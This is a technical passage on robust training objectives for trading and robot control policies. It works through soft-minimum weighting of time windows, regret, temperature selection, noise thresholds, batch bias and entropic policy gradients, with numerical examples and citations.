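Suppose a policy faces two regimes. In regime A it scores 0.5, and the best achievable score is 1.5. In regime B it scores −1.0, and no policy can do better, perhaps because prices move at random and trading costs are unavoidable. At τ = 1, the soft minimum of the raw scores puts 82% of the weight on B and 18% on A. If the policy then reaches 1.5 in A, B's weight rises to 92%. If regret replaces the raw scores, A starts with 73% of the weight, and once the policy reaches 1.5 there, both regimes have zero regret and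 equal weight.

On a finite sample, B's measured gradient is not exactly zero, because a policy can always find something in B to fit. B's large weight can therefore make the policy worse in A, as well as slow down its learning there. Suppose a change raises B's score by 0.05 by exploiting accidents in the training data, but lowers A's by 0.15. The soft minimum of the raw scores rises by 0.01, so training accepts the change. With regret, the objective falls by 0.10, so training rejects it.

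*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss. It illustrates the difference with two sources of numbers, one that always produces 0.1 and one that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate of both means, with squared error as the loss.

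| Estimate | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, which lowers the loss on the random source by 0.03 but is far from the constant source's value. No estimate can bring the loss on the random source below 0.25, and this unavoidable loss dominates the comparison. Regret subtracts the best available loss for each source, which removes most of the unavoidable loss, so minimising regret selects 0.3.

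Minimizing the largest regret can also select the worse model, as a second example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. One model has a loss of 0.5 in the first regime and 0.9 in the second. Another has a loss of just over 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second, so it seems clearly better overall. But a third model has a loss of 0 in the first regime and 1 in the second, and regret in the first regime is measured against that loss of 0. The second model's largest regret is then just over 0.5 and the first model's is exactly 0.5, so minimax regret selects the first. Regret is a poor guide when the best score in a regime belongs to a specialist that no general policy could match.

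The main drawback of regret is that it requires an estimate of the best achievable score. Agarwal and Zhang fit a separate model to each distribution, then repeatedly retrain a shared model while shifting weight towards the distributions with the highest regret. Each round requires solving a complete training problem. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids this repeated retraining by updating the models and the distribution weights together in small steps. The method trains one specialist model for each distribution alongside the shared model, and uses each specialist's current loss as the estimate of the best achievable loss on that distribution.

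A specialist that is still learning makes the best achievable loss look higher than it is, so the shared model's regret looks too small. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks quickly enough for the optimisation error to fall at a nearly optimal rate. Their proof assumes convex losses, which neural network policies do not have. They also describe a simpler version that trains the specialists before the shared model, and note that language-model researchers had already used similar procedures.

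The larger difficulty with trading windows is that a specialist trained on 63 days can memorise them. Even a trader who knew only the direction of each day's move in one asset and always took a position of the same size would have an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 21 if returns were normal with a mean of zero. Subtracting a policy's score from such a ratio is a poor guide to what the policy could have learned. The best achievable score has to be estimated from data outside the window or with a much simpler class of policies.

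A practical substitute is to subtract the score of a fixed reference policy, such as a passive portfolio, over the same days. This measures improvement over the reference instead of true regret, but it can reduce noise because some of the same luck affects both scores. If the two return series have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their quarterly Sharpe ratios is about 0.9, compared with 2.0 for either ratio alone. Below a correlation of 0.5, subtracting the reference adds noise. Agarwal and Zhang likewise cite the lower variance of regret to explain why, for squared losses and convex model classes, they need fewer samples to estimate regret than to estimate worst-case loss.

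The raw score still matters for deciding whether to use the policy at all, since a regime with zero regret can lose money.

### Putting scores on a common scale

The soft minimum compares scores by their differences, so the scores need a common scale. Suppose one reward channel runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100. If a policy scores a perfect 1 on the first and a poor 30 on the second, then at τ = 1 the adversary puts almost all its weight on the first channel, which cannot improve.

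Normalisation can solve this only if it treats the channels differently, because applying the same shift or rescaling to every score changes at most the effective temperature. Adjusting each regime or channel separately changes the objective the policy is trained on.

Subtracting a channel's own average removes its level. If safety scores range from 0.1 to 0.2 and formatting scores from 0.8 to 0.9, the two channels look identical after this subtraction, even though the model is failing at safety and doing well at formatting. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation magnifies channels that vary little, along with any noise in them, because it also scales up their gradients.

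Separate scaling can be useful when it reflects how reliable the scores are. In a variant of their method, Agarwal and Zhang divide each distribution's regret by a number that grows with its distance from the training data, so distributions with more uncertain estimates have less influence on the worst case. When one model is best for every distribution, the error guarantee for each distribution depends on its own uncertainty instead of the largest uncertainty among them.

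Yang and colleagues base each yearly score on annualised return and maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from a peak. They pass each quantity through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, centred on a reference level. They then raise each result to a power that sets its importance and multiply the two together. They also reduce the score if the strategy trades too rarely. Otherwise, a strategy could earn a good drawdown score by hardly trading.

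The sigmoid also hides differences between very bad years. In its scaled units, an improvement from 0.5 below the reference level to 0.5 above it raises the result by 0.24, while an improvement from 6 below to 5 below raises it by only 0.004. In gradient training, the worst window would therefore have the largest weight but almost no gradient. Yang and colleagues' method compares complete programs instead of following a numerical gradient, so the flattening does less harm, though two disastrous years still get nearly the same value.

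The Sharpe ratio is itself a normalised score, so quarters with the same ratio can have different losses. A quarter with a mean daily return of −0.05% and a standard deviation of 0.5% has an annualised ratio of −1.6 and loses about 3%. A quarter with −0.20% and 2.0% has the same ratio but loses about 12%. Wood and colleagues reduce this difference by taking smaller positions in assets with high estimated volatility, which works to the extent that the estimates are right.

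### Adding the average back

Most investors care about their long-run result as well as their worst quarters. Wood and colleagues therefore train DeePM to maximise a mixed objective:

pooled Sharpe ratio + λ × SoftMin of the window Sharpe ratios.

The pooled Sharpe ratio is the mean divided by the standard deviation of a single return series made by joining all the windows. It differs from the mean of the windows' separate Sharpe ratios, sometimes even in sign. Suppose a calm quarter has a mean daily return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 0.5%, and a turbulent quarter has −0.10% and 2.0%. Their annualised Sharpe ratios are 1.59 and −0.79, which average 0.40. But the policy lost money overall, with a mean return of −0.025% a day over the two quarters. The pooled standard deviation is 1.46%, so the pooled Sharpe ratio is −0.27.

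The reason is that a window's mean return equals its Sharpe ratio times its standard deviation. For B windows of equal length, therefore,

pooled SR = (1/B) Σ (σ_b / σ_pool) SR_b,

where σ_b is the standard deviation within window b and σ_pool is that of the whole series. Volatile windows count for more, in line with their effect on the investor's money. If volatility is steady across windows, the pooled ratio and the mean ratio nearly agree.

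Wood and colleagues instead argue for pooling because the mean of the window ratios is biased and has a higher variance. Neither problem is large here. A formula by Opdyke, given in Portfolio Optimizer's *The Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio*, implies an upward bias of 0.8% for 63 normally distributed daily returns. The average of B independent window ratios has about the same standard error as the pooled ratio. The difference in volatility weighting is a stronger reason to pool.

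Yang and colleagues compared a whole-period score with a mean of yearly scores when searching for programs to trade Chinese shares. Programs found with the whole-period score had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.77 on later data, compared with 0.44 for those found with the mean of yearly scores. Each average covers only three runs, and the scores combined return and drawdown instead of using Sharpe ratios, so the result is only loosely relevant to DeePM.

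In the mixed objective, τ determines how the adversary divides its weight among the windows, and λ determines how much of the total weight it controls. If volatility is steady, the pooled ratio gives each window a weight of about 1/B and the soft minimum adds λq_b. Window b's share of the total is then

(1/B + λq_b) / (1 + λ).

For the four windows scoring 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the worst window has the following shares:

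| λ | Worst window's share at τ = 1 | Highest possible share at any τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average only) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Soft minimum only | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Lowering τ cannot make up for a small λ. The change discussed earlier raises the best score from 2.0 to 3.0 and lowers the worst from −1.0 to −1.5. The average rises by 0.125, and at τ = 1 the soft minimum falls by 0.36, so the mixed objective rejects the change only if λ is above about 0.34. The soft minimum cannot fall by more than 0.5 at any temperature, because no window's score falls by more than that. Training therefore accepts the change at any τ if λ is below 0.25.

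A small λ also limits the damage from a misleading window. With 64 windows, the batch size in DeePM, and λ = 0.1, a window gets at most about 11% of the total weight, even if the adversary puts all its weight on it. Every window keeps at least 1.4%, so the policy still learns from the good ones. These limits assume that the pooled ratio and the window ratios are in the same units. Annualising only the window ratios would multiply the effective λ by 15.9.

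Wood and colleagues give λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2 for their main model in the training protocol and list of hyperparameters, but λ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5 in the results section. Both values of λ are too small for the objective to reject the change in the example. The researchers chose the settings by the Sharpe ratio on validation data, without the soft-minimum term, so they selected for average performance rather than performance in the worst windows. Their published comparisons include a version without the soft minimum and versions with other temperatures, but none with a different positive λ, so they do not show how much the results depend on λ.

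## Setting the temperature

The temperature τ determines how large a gain in a good window is needed to make up for a loss in a bad one. The adversarial weights on two windows differ by a factor of exp(gap/τ), and the gap between the best and worst of the four example windows (2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0) is 3.0. For small changes, each point lost in the worst window cancels a gain of 1.8 points in the best one at τ = 5, 20 points at τ = 1, and about 3.3 million points at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.2, almost any change that hurts the worst window lowers the objective.

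The effective number of windows expresses this as a count, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared adversarial weights. It equals B when the weights are equal and 1 when one window has all the weight. For the four example windows, it is 3.8 at τ = 5, 1.9 at τ = 1 and 1.0 at τ = 0.2.

The temperature also affects how much the trained policy's results vary between windows. For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that raising the tilt (1/τ) slightly from zero reduces the variance of the losses at the solution. They do not prove this for neural networks. Results can also become more even partly because they get worse in the good windows.

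### The mean–variance approximation

The approximation mean − variance/(2τ), which holds when τ is large compared with the spread of the scores, follows in three steps:

1. Write each score as the mean plus a deviation d_b. The mean then comes out of the logarithm, which leaves SoftMin = mean − τ log[(1/B) Σ exp(−d_b/τ)].
2. If d_b/τ is small, exp(−d_b/τ) is about 1 − d_b/τ + d_b²/(2τ²). The deviations average to zero and their squares average to the variance, so the average inside the logarithm is about 1 + variance/(2τ²).
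3. For small x, log(1 + x) is about x. Multiplying by −τ gives SoftMin ≈ mean − variance/(2τ).

For the example at τ = 5, this is 0.625 − 1.172/10 = 0.508, and the exact value is 0.506. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026), a study of simulated robots, gives further terms of the series. The next term is the average cubed deviation divided by 6τ², which lowers the result when there is a long tail of bad scores.

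| τ | Exact soft minimum | Mean − variance/(2τ) | With the cubed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.332 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.039 | −0.029 |
| 0.5 | −0.341 | −0.547 | −0.820 |
| 0.2 | −0.723 | −2.305 | −4.014 |

At τ = 1, the mean–variance formula is close to the soft minimum only because the cubed term (−0.068) and the one after it (+0.062) nearly cancel. At lower temperatures, adding the cubed term makes the approximation worse. Below τ ≈ 0.36, the formula gives a value lower than the worst score, which the soft minimum never does.

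The formula can also greatly overestimate the soft minimum, even when τ is larger than the standard deviation. Suppose 63 windows score 1.0 and one scores −5.0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.74. At τ = 1, the formula gives 0.63, but the exact soft minimum is −0.99. One very low score among 64 adds little to the variance, but it contributes most of the exponential average.

Training on the approximation itself is risky because its gradient gives window b the weight (1/B)(1 − d_b/τ), which is negative for any window scoring more than τ above the mean. At τ = 1, the best window in the example would have a weight of −0.09, so training would push its score down. The soft minimum avoids this problem because its weights are always positive.

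### Temperature has the units of the score

The scores enter the weights only through s_b/τ. Multiplying every score by a constant c therefore has the same effect on the weights as dividing τ by c:

SoftMin at τ of the scores c·s_b = c × SoftMin at τ/c of the scores s_b.

A temperature of 0.2 on annualised Sharpe ratios thus corresponds to about 0.013 on daily ones, which are smaller by a factor of 15.9.

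Anyone reproducing DeePM needs to know whether the Sharpe ratios are annualised. In the main text, Wood and colleagues define the pooled ratio without an annualisation factor, but the gradient formulas in their appendix multiply both the pooled and the window ratios by √252. If two quarters have annualised ratios 5.0 apart, then at τ = 0.2 the worse quarter has about 70 billion times the weight of the better one. With daily ratios and the same τ, the worse quarter would have only 4.8 times the weight.

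The effect of a given temperature τ can also change when the units stay the same. Moving from quarterly to annual windows halves the sampling error of an annualised Sharpe ratio, so the scores are usually closer together and the same τ reweights them less. The ratio of τ to the standard deviation of the scores is easier to compare across projects than τ alone.

### When noise picks the worst windows

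Suppose a policy has the same true score in 64 windows, and the measured scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. No window should get extra weight, but the adversary will still give more weight to windows where noise lowered the measured score.

Ignoring factors that vary slowly, about 64 × exp(−x²/2) windows score near x standard deviations below the mean. Each has a weight proportional to exp(xs/τ), so their combined weight peaks at x = s/τ. However, the expected number of windows falls below one at x = √(2 log 64), or about 2.9. If s/τ is larger than this, the peak lies beyond the worst window in the batch, and the few lowest scores supply most of the weight. The threshold is therefore

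τ = s/√(2 log 64) ≈ 0.35s.

For quarterly Sharpe ratios, with a sampling error of about 2.0, the threshold is 0.69.

Physicists call this the freezing transition of the random energy model, which Derrida introduced to describe disordered magnets. Monthus and Garel, in *On the critical weight statistics of the Random Energy Model*, give a threshold for 2^N energy levels with variance N/2 that reduces to the same formula. *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) states the formula directly for m normal terms. *Vortex statistics in a disordered two-dimensional XY model* explains that the lowest energy dominates the sum below the threshold, while a finite fraction of the levels typically contributes above it.

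With only 64 windows, the change is gradual. The following table uses 64 scores at evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.0. Real batches will vary around these figures.

| τ | Weight of the worst window | Effective number of windows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 55 |
| 2 | 10% | 29 |
| 1.4 | 18% | 16 |
| 1 | 29% | 7.8 |
| 0.69 (threshold) | 49% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 2.0 |
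| 0.2 | 98% | 1.1 |

Even at τ = 1, above the threshold, one window gets 29% of the weight through bad luck alone. For very large batches with τ below the threshold, Monthus and Garel give the average sum of squared weights as one minus the ratio of τ to the threshold. At τ = 0.2 this is 0.71, which corresponds to an effective number of windows of about 1.4. That is a little higher than the table's 1.1 because the two worst windows in a random batch sometimes nearly tie.

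Research on importance sampling leads to the same threshold. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another, much as the soft minimum reweights windows. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, where KL is the divergence between the two distributions. For normal scores, KL is s²/(2τ²), and setting exp(KL) equal to 64 again gives τ = s/√(2 log 64).

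With s = 2.0, this rule calls for about 7 windows at τ = 1, 3,000 at τ = 0.5 and 5 × 10²¹ at τ = 0.2. These are minimums, because the theorem also needs a margin for fluctuations in the log weights. A margin of one standard deviation raises the requirement at τ = 1 from 7 to 55. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) therefore gives the working condition as a sample much larger than exp(KL).

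*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests two remedies for a sample that is too small: collecting more data or reducing the divergence, which here means raising τ. Adding windows helps little because the threshold depends on the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from 64 windows to 1,000 lowers it only from 0.69 to 0.54. Reducing the noise in each score works better because the threshold is proportional to s. In a simulator, four times as many runs per setting would halve the threshold.

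Raising τ limits the damage from noise but does not help the adversary find the truly weak windows. Suppose the true scores and the noise are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.0. Only a fifth of the variance in the measured scores then comes from real differences, so a window that scores 5.0 below average is, on average, truly weaker by 1.0, whatever the temperature. Correcting for this by shrinking each score to a fifth of its distance from the mean has the same effect on the weights as multiplying τ by five.

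These figures assume independent, normal noise of the same size in every window. Heavier tails would produce more extreme scores and concentrate the weights further. Repeated training passes over historical data do not average the noise away, because an unlucky quarter contains the same returns each time, whereas a simulator can draw new noise on every pass.

Both temperatures that Wood and colleagues report for DeePM, 0.2 and 0.5, are below the threshold of 0.69 for a batch of 64 quarterly windows. Even so, one unlucky quarter need not control the training, because with λ = 0.1 the pooled Sharpe ratio still gives every window some weight. If volatility is steady and the adversary puts all its weight on one window, the combined weights still have an effective number of about 42. Splitting the batch into groups also keeps the adversary's own effective number at or above the number of groups.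 Being below the threshold is therefore a reason for caution about the soft-minimum term. In DeePM's comparison, an intermediate temperature did better than 0.05 or 1.

### Fixed and budgeted temperatures

A fixed τ is the simplest choice. The objective stays the same throughout training, so its values are comparable from one step to the next, and the weights even out as the scores do. But a value that suits a trained policy may be far too low at the start. If an untrained policy's scores are five times as spread out, the same τ acts like one a fifth as large, and one or two windows may get most of the weight early in training.

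A KL budget avoids this by choosing τ again at each step. The designer sets the divergence that the adversary may use, and the program finds the temperature at which the weights use exactly that amount. Kim and Sreenath derive this condition by differentiating the worst-case value with respect to the inverse temperature η = 1/τ. The derivative is (budget − KL)/η², which is zero only when the divergence equals the budget. Because the divergence falls steadily as τ rises, a simple search will find the answer:

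1. Choose one temperature that is clearly too low and another that is clearly too high.
2. Compute the weights and their divergence at a temperature between them.
3. If the divergence is above the budget, the temperature is too low, so replace the lower limit with it. Otherwise replace the upper limit.
4. Repeat until the divergence is close enough to the budget.

For the four example windows, a budget of 0.508 gives τ = 1. If the scores change to 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5, the same budget gives τ ≈ 1.35. The search uses only the scores already computed, so it adds negligible computation for a batch of 64 windows.

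Kim and Sreenath use this search to reweight a set of simulators with different physical settings. They trained a simulated two-legged walker and tested it with its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque scaled by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. Replacing the reweighting with uniform sampling lowered returns outside the training range of 0.8 to 1.2. The comparison supports using some reweighting but does not show whether a budget works better than a well-chosen fixed temperature.

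With a budget, as in EVaR, the adversary also exploits differences in scores that are only noise. For a large batch of normally distributed scores, a budget C sets τ to about the standard deviation of the scores divided by √(2C). A budget of 1 therefore gives τ ≈ 0.7 standard deviations, whether the spread comes from real differences between regimes or from luck. A lower limit on τ prevents it from shrinking indefinitely with the noise, and Kim and Sreenath similarly restrict their inverse temperature to a fixed range.

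A budget also limits the effective number of windows. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives the inequality exp(KL) ≤ 1 + χ², where χ² is another measure of the distance between two distributions. For weights on B equally likely windows, 1 + χ² equals B divided by the effective number, so the effective number is at most B × exp(−KL). With 64 windows and a budget of 1.39, it is at most 16 and may be lower.

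### Training the temperature with the policy

Maximising SoftMin − τC over the policy and the temperature τ together, where C = −log(1−α) is EVaR's budget, avoids the separate search. But if τ is updated by small gradient steps, it may lag when the scores change quickly, so the adversary can be over or under its budget for much of the run. τ also heads towards zero if α is high enough for EVaR to equal the hard minimum.

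Kim and Sreenath train a neural network to predict a separate temperature for each state and action of the robot. They prove that an error of size δ in the inverse temperature changes the worst-case value by at most a constant times δ². The weights, and therefore the gradient, are more sensitive to such errors. In the four-window example, raising τ from 1.0 to 1.1 changes the EVaR by less than 1% but reduces the worst window's weight by 5%, from 0.71 to 0.67.

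In their tests, the predicted temperatures generally gave more robust policies than a search limited to a few iterations. That result matters little for window-level training, which needs only one temperature per batch, so the search can run to completion.

The temperature update should maximise SoftMin − τC over τ, because the maximum is at the correct temperature. Minimising it would push τ towards infinity, since −τC has no lower limit. As printed, the loss for Kim and Sreenath's temperature network includes the worst-case value with the sign that minimises it, but their algorithm then uses bisection to bring the temperature back to the budget.

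### Annealing the temperature

Annealing starts with a high τ and lowers it during training. Early on, a low score may only mean that the policy has not yet learned a skill it needs everywhere, so there is little reason to concentrate on a few windows. A high τ lets all windows contribute, and lowering it later shifts training toward the remaining weaknesses. Montero and colleagues also use a schedule when training language models.

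Lowering τ during training changes the objective's value even if the policy stays the same. Going from τ = 5 to τ = 0.2 lowers the soft minimum of the four example scores from 0.51 to −0.72. A program that stops training when the objective falls could therefore stop when performance has not dropped, so it should track progress at one fixed temperature or with a separate measure.

Lower temperatures may also require smaller steps. For smooth, strongly convex losses, Li and colleagues prove that the objective's maximum curvature grows in proportion to 1/τ as τ approaches zero. In that range, cutting τ to a fifth also cuts the largest safe step for plain gradient descent to about a fifth. In *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025), Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan used learning rates 100 times smaller for a positive tilt than for average-loss training in a regression task, and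 mostly five times smaller in a classification task. Their objective omits the logarithm, so its weights do not sum to one and can grow without limit. The soft minimum should therefore need smaller reductions.

### Choosing the temperature by validation

Validation means training with several temperatures and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Unlike the other methods, it directly tests whether a temperature helps on new data. Yıldırım and colleagues still list automatic selection of the tilt as future work.

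With market data, the difficulty is the short validation record. DeePM trains its first model on data from 1990 to 2010 and holds back the last 10%, about two years, for validation. An annualised Sharpe ratio over two years has a standard error of about 0.7. Comparing two policies on the same days removes some of the noise they share, but even if their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the difference in their Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.3. Using several periods or random seeds can help, although seeds tested on the same days share the noise from those days.

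The validation score also affects which temperature is chosen. Average performance tends to favour a higher temperature, which may not suit someone who cannot survive a bad quarter. Using the worst quarter matches that person's aim but is noisier. If eight quarters are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.0, the worst score has a standard error of about 1.2. A soft minimum is a reasonable compromise if every candidate is validated at the same fixed temperature. Otherwise, policies validated at higher temperatures would seem better simply because their soft minimum is closer to the mean.

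### A procedure using the effective number of windows

The effective number increases with τ unless all the scores are equal, so bisection can also find the temperature that gives a chosen effective number. The following procedure combines this search with the noise calculation. The factor of two and the target of a quarter are starting points, not established rules.

1. Fix the units of the score and estimate its noise, s. For an annualised Sharpe ratio over 63 days, s is about 2.0. In a simulator, repeat the same setting with the same policy and measure the spread.
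2. Calculate s/√(2 log B) and use twice this value as the lower limit for τ. For 64 quarterly windows the limit is about 1.4, at which noise alone leaves an effective number of about 16.
3. Train on the average for a short time, then find the τ that makes the effective number a quarter of B. Use this value or the lower limit, whichever is higher.
4. Shuffle the policy's daily returns across all the windows and recompute the scores several times. Shuffling removes the regimes but keeps the same returns. If the effective number at the chosen τ is usually about as low as before, noise can explain the original reweighting, and there is little case for a lower temperature.
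5. Try a few temperatures around the chosen one on validation data, with the same score for all of them.
6. During training, record the effective number, the largest weight and the windows with the most weight. Wood and colleagues recommend reading the weights in this way, as a list of the policy's current stress scenarios. If the same window stays at the top and its score does not improve, check its data and ask whether any policy could do better there.

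A training record can be inadequate even when the effective number is high. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that sample variance is an unreliable test of whether importance sampling has converged, and the effective number has the same weakness because it uses only the windows in the batch. A record without a crisis can have nearly equal weights at almost any reasonable temperature, even if the policy would fail badly in a crisis.

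## Computing the gradient from batches and sampled rollouts

Most programs train on small batches because the intermediate results needed to compute a gradient over the whole record rarely fit in memory. This is harmless when the objective is an average, since the average of the batch gradients equals the gradient of the whole. The same is not true of the soft minimum, because each adversarial weight is one window's exponential divided by the sum over all windows, and a batch of two windows does not include the scores of the other 62.

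### Small batches give optimistic estimates

Computing a soft minimum for each batch and averaging the results gives an estimate that is too high on average. A random batch's average of exp(−s/τ) is correct in expectation, but by Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of that average is too low in expectation. Multiplying by −τ then makes the soft minimum too high. Averaging over more batches does not reduce this error, because they all have the same bias.

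For the four windows scoring 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 at τ = 1, averaging over every possible batch gives:

| Windows per batch | Average soft minimum | Average weight on the worst window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

Small batches therefore act like a higher temperature. With one window per batch, the weight is always 1 and the method becomes ordinary training on the mean. Yıldırım and colleagues point out that this happens when data arrive one example at a time.

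For larger batches, the bias is roughly τ(B/N − 1)/(2n), where B is the number of windows in the record, N is their effective number and n is the number drawn independently for each batch. With 64 windows, an effective number of 16 and batches of 16, the estimate is too high by about 0.09τ. If the effective number is 2, the formula gives a bias of about τ. The approximation is unreliable when the bias is that large, but the batch is clearly too small.

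A separate problem is numerical overflow. At τ = 0.2, a score of −2.3 gives exp(11.5), which is beyond the range of 16-bit floating-point numbers, and a score of −18 is too much for 32-bit ones. The remedy is to subtract the largest exponent, which belongs to the lowest score, m:

SoftMin = m − τ log [ (1/B) Σ exp(−(s_b − m)/τ) ].

The largest exponential is now 1, and any that underflow to zero are too small to matter. The rewritten expression has the same value as the original, so the batch bias remains.

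### A running normaliser

Li and colleagues reduce the bias by carrying an estimate of the average exponential from one batch to the next. In terms of scores, each step of their solver works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of windows and average exp(−s/τ) over it.
2. Move the running average, Â, a fixed fraction of the way towards that result.
3. Multiply each window's gradient by exp(−s_b/τ)/Â, average over the batch and update the policy.

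The weights in a batch no longer have to add up to one. Suppose Â has reached its correct value of 0.957 for the four windows. A batch with scores 2.0 and 1.0 then has an average weight of 0.26, while one with scores 0.5 and −1.0 has an average weight of 1.74. Normalising within each batch would give both the same total influence. However, Â lags behind the policy. If scores have recently improved, Â is too large and the steps are too short, although the relative weights within a batch are still correct.

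For strongly convex losses, Li and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from the best parameters falls at a rate of e^(2t)/k after k steps, where t = 1/τ and the losses span a range of 1. For a range of r, the factor e^(2t) becomes exp(2r/τ). With a range of 3, it is about 400 at τ = 1 and 10 trillion at τ = 0.2. They found that moderate tilts converged much better than this worst-case bound. The proof also covers a version that draws two independent batches per step, one for the gradients and one for Â. Their experiments use a single batch, which needs less computation and performed similarly in a direct comparison. In all their case studies, the tilted solvers took at most two to three times as long as training on the average loss.

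Yıldırım and colleagues' objective omits the logarithm, which amounts to fixing Â at 1. This doesn't change which policy ranks highest, and the gradient is unbiased even with one window per batch. However, the step sizes vary widely. At τ = 0.2, a window scoring −1.0 has a weight of 148 and one scoring 2.0 has a weight of 0.00005.

Li and colleagues also describe a solver for grouped data that samples a group with probability proportional to its tilted weight, then trains on examples from that group. Applied to windows, the solver would sample high-loss windows more often instead of giving them large weights. But it updates a group's stored loss only when it samples that group, so if a window's loss rises after it was last sampled, the stored value may stay too low for a long time.

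### Two passes over the same batch

DeePM needs statistics from the whole batch for another reason as well: the pooled Sharpe ratio depends on the mean and standard deviation of every return. Wood and colleagues compute the exact gradient by processing the batch in small pieces, twice:

1. Run the policy on each piece without storing the intermediate results. Keep only the sum of the returns and the sum of their squares, for each window and for the whole batch.
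2. Use these sums to calculate the Sharpe ratios and adversarial weights.
3. Run the policy on each piece again, this time storing what the gradient needs. Calculate the derivative of the objective with respect to each daily return from a formula, and pass it back through the network.

Leaving out the small constants that prevent division by zero, the derivative of a window's annualised Sharpe ratio with respect to one day's return R is

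√252/(Lσ_b) × [1 − μ_b(R − μ_b)/σ_b²],

where L is the number of days and μ_b and σ_b are the window's mean and standard deviation. In a losing window μ_b is negative, so the formula rewards gains on good days more than gains on bad ones, which spreads the returns out. A quarter with a mean daily return of −0.05% and a standard deviation of 0.5% has a ratio of −1.59. Doubling the standard deviation "improves" it to −0.79, although the average loss is the same. This flaw matters more under a soft minimum than under an average, because losing windows have most of the weight.

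The two-pass gradient matches the full-batch gradient only if four conditions hold:

- No layer mixes information between samples in a piece, as batch normalisation does.
- No layer updates stored values while the policy runs forward.
- Both passes use the same data in the same order, with the same grouping of windows.
- Random operations give the same results both times. DeePM randomly switches off 30% to 50% of units during training, so the program resets the random seed for each piece.

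The extra computation is one forward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so this adds about a third to the computation for each gradient step.

"Exact" here means exact for the batch, not for the whole training record. For DeePM's first model, the difference should be small, since about 18 years of training data contain about 72 separate quarters and a batch holds 64.

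How windows are grouped matters more, because averaging soft minima over groups of K windows weakens the adversary. At K = 1 the term becomes the plain mean of the window Sharpe ratios, and τ has no effect. Wood and colleagues list the batch size, τ and λ but not K, so the strength of their adversary is unknown. Grouping is not needed to save memory, because every window's score is available after the first pass.

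### Updating the weights multiplicatively

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, stores the weights themselves. It trains a model for its worst group of examples, and the same algorithm works for windows:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Multiply each window's weight by exp(−ηs_b), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Update the policy with the weighted gradient, then repeat with the new scores.

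The weights change gradually and carry over between batches. After k updates, a window's weight is proportional to exp(−ηk × its average score so far), which is the soft-minimum weight for those average scores at temperature 1/(ηk). The effective temperature therefore falls with each update, and the algorithm approaches the hard minimum. If the four example scores stayed fixed and η were 0.1, the worst window's weight would be 0.34 after 2 updates, 0.71 after 10 and over 0.99 after 50.

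Raising the old weight to the power 1 − ητ before each multiplication makes the method optimize the soft minimum instead. With fixed scores, the weights then settle at values proportional to exp(−s_b/τ).

### Policy gradients with exponential weights

DeePM can differentiate its score because a portfolio's return is a known function of its positions. There is no such formula when the reward depends on whether a robot falls or how a human rates a response, so policy-gradient methods sample actions from the policy, record the total reward R of each episode, and make the actions from better episodes more likely.

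Applied to episodes, the soft minimum is J = −τ log E[exp(−R/τ)]. Its gradient follows in three steps:

1. The policy's parameters affect the probability p of each episode but not the reward once the episode is fixed. Since ∇p = p∇log p, the gradient of E[exp(−R/τ)] is E[exp(−R/τ) ∇log p].
2. The environment's own probabilities do not depend on the parameters, so ∇log p is the sum of ∇log π(action | state) over the episode, where π is the policy. Call this sum g.
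3. Differentiating the logarithm gives ∇J = E[−τ exp(−(R − J)/τ) g].

*Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) derives the same expression for robot controllers. Every multiplier in it is negative, so each sampled episode pushes the policy away from the actions taken in it, most strongly for bad episodes. Adding τ to every multiplier leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the average of g is zero. The multiplier then becomes τ[1 − exp(−(R − J)/τ)], which is positive for episodes that do better than J.

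| Episode reward | Multiplier at τ = 5 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| −1.0 | −1.76 | −1.84 | −0.60 |

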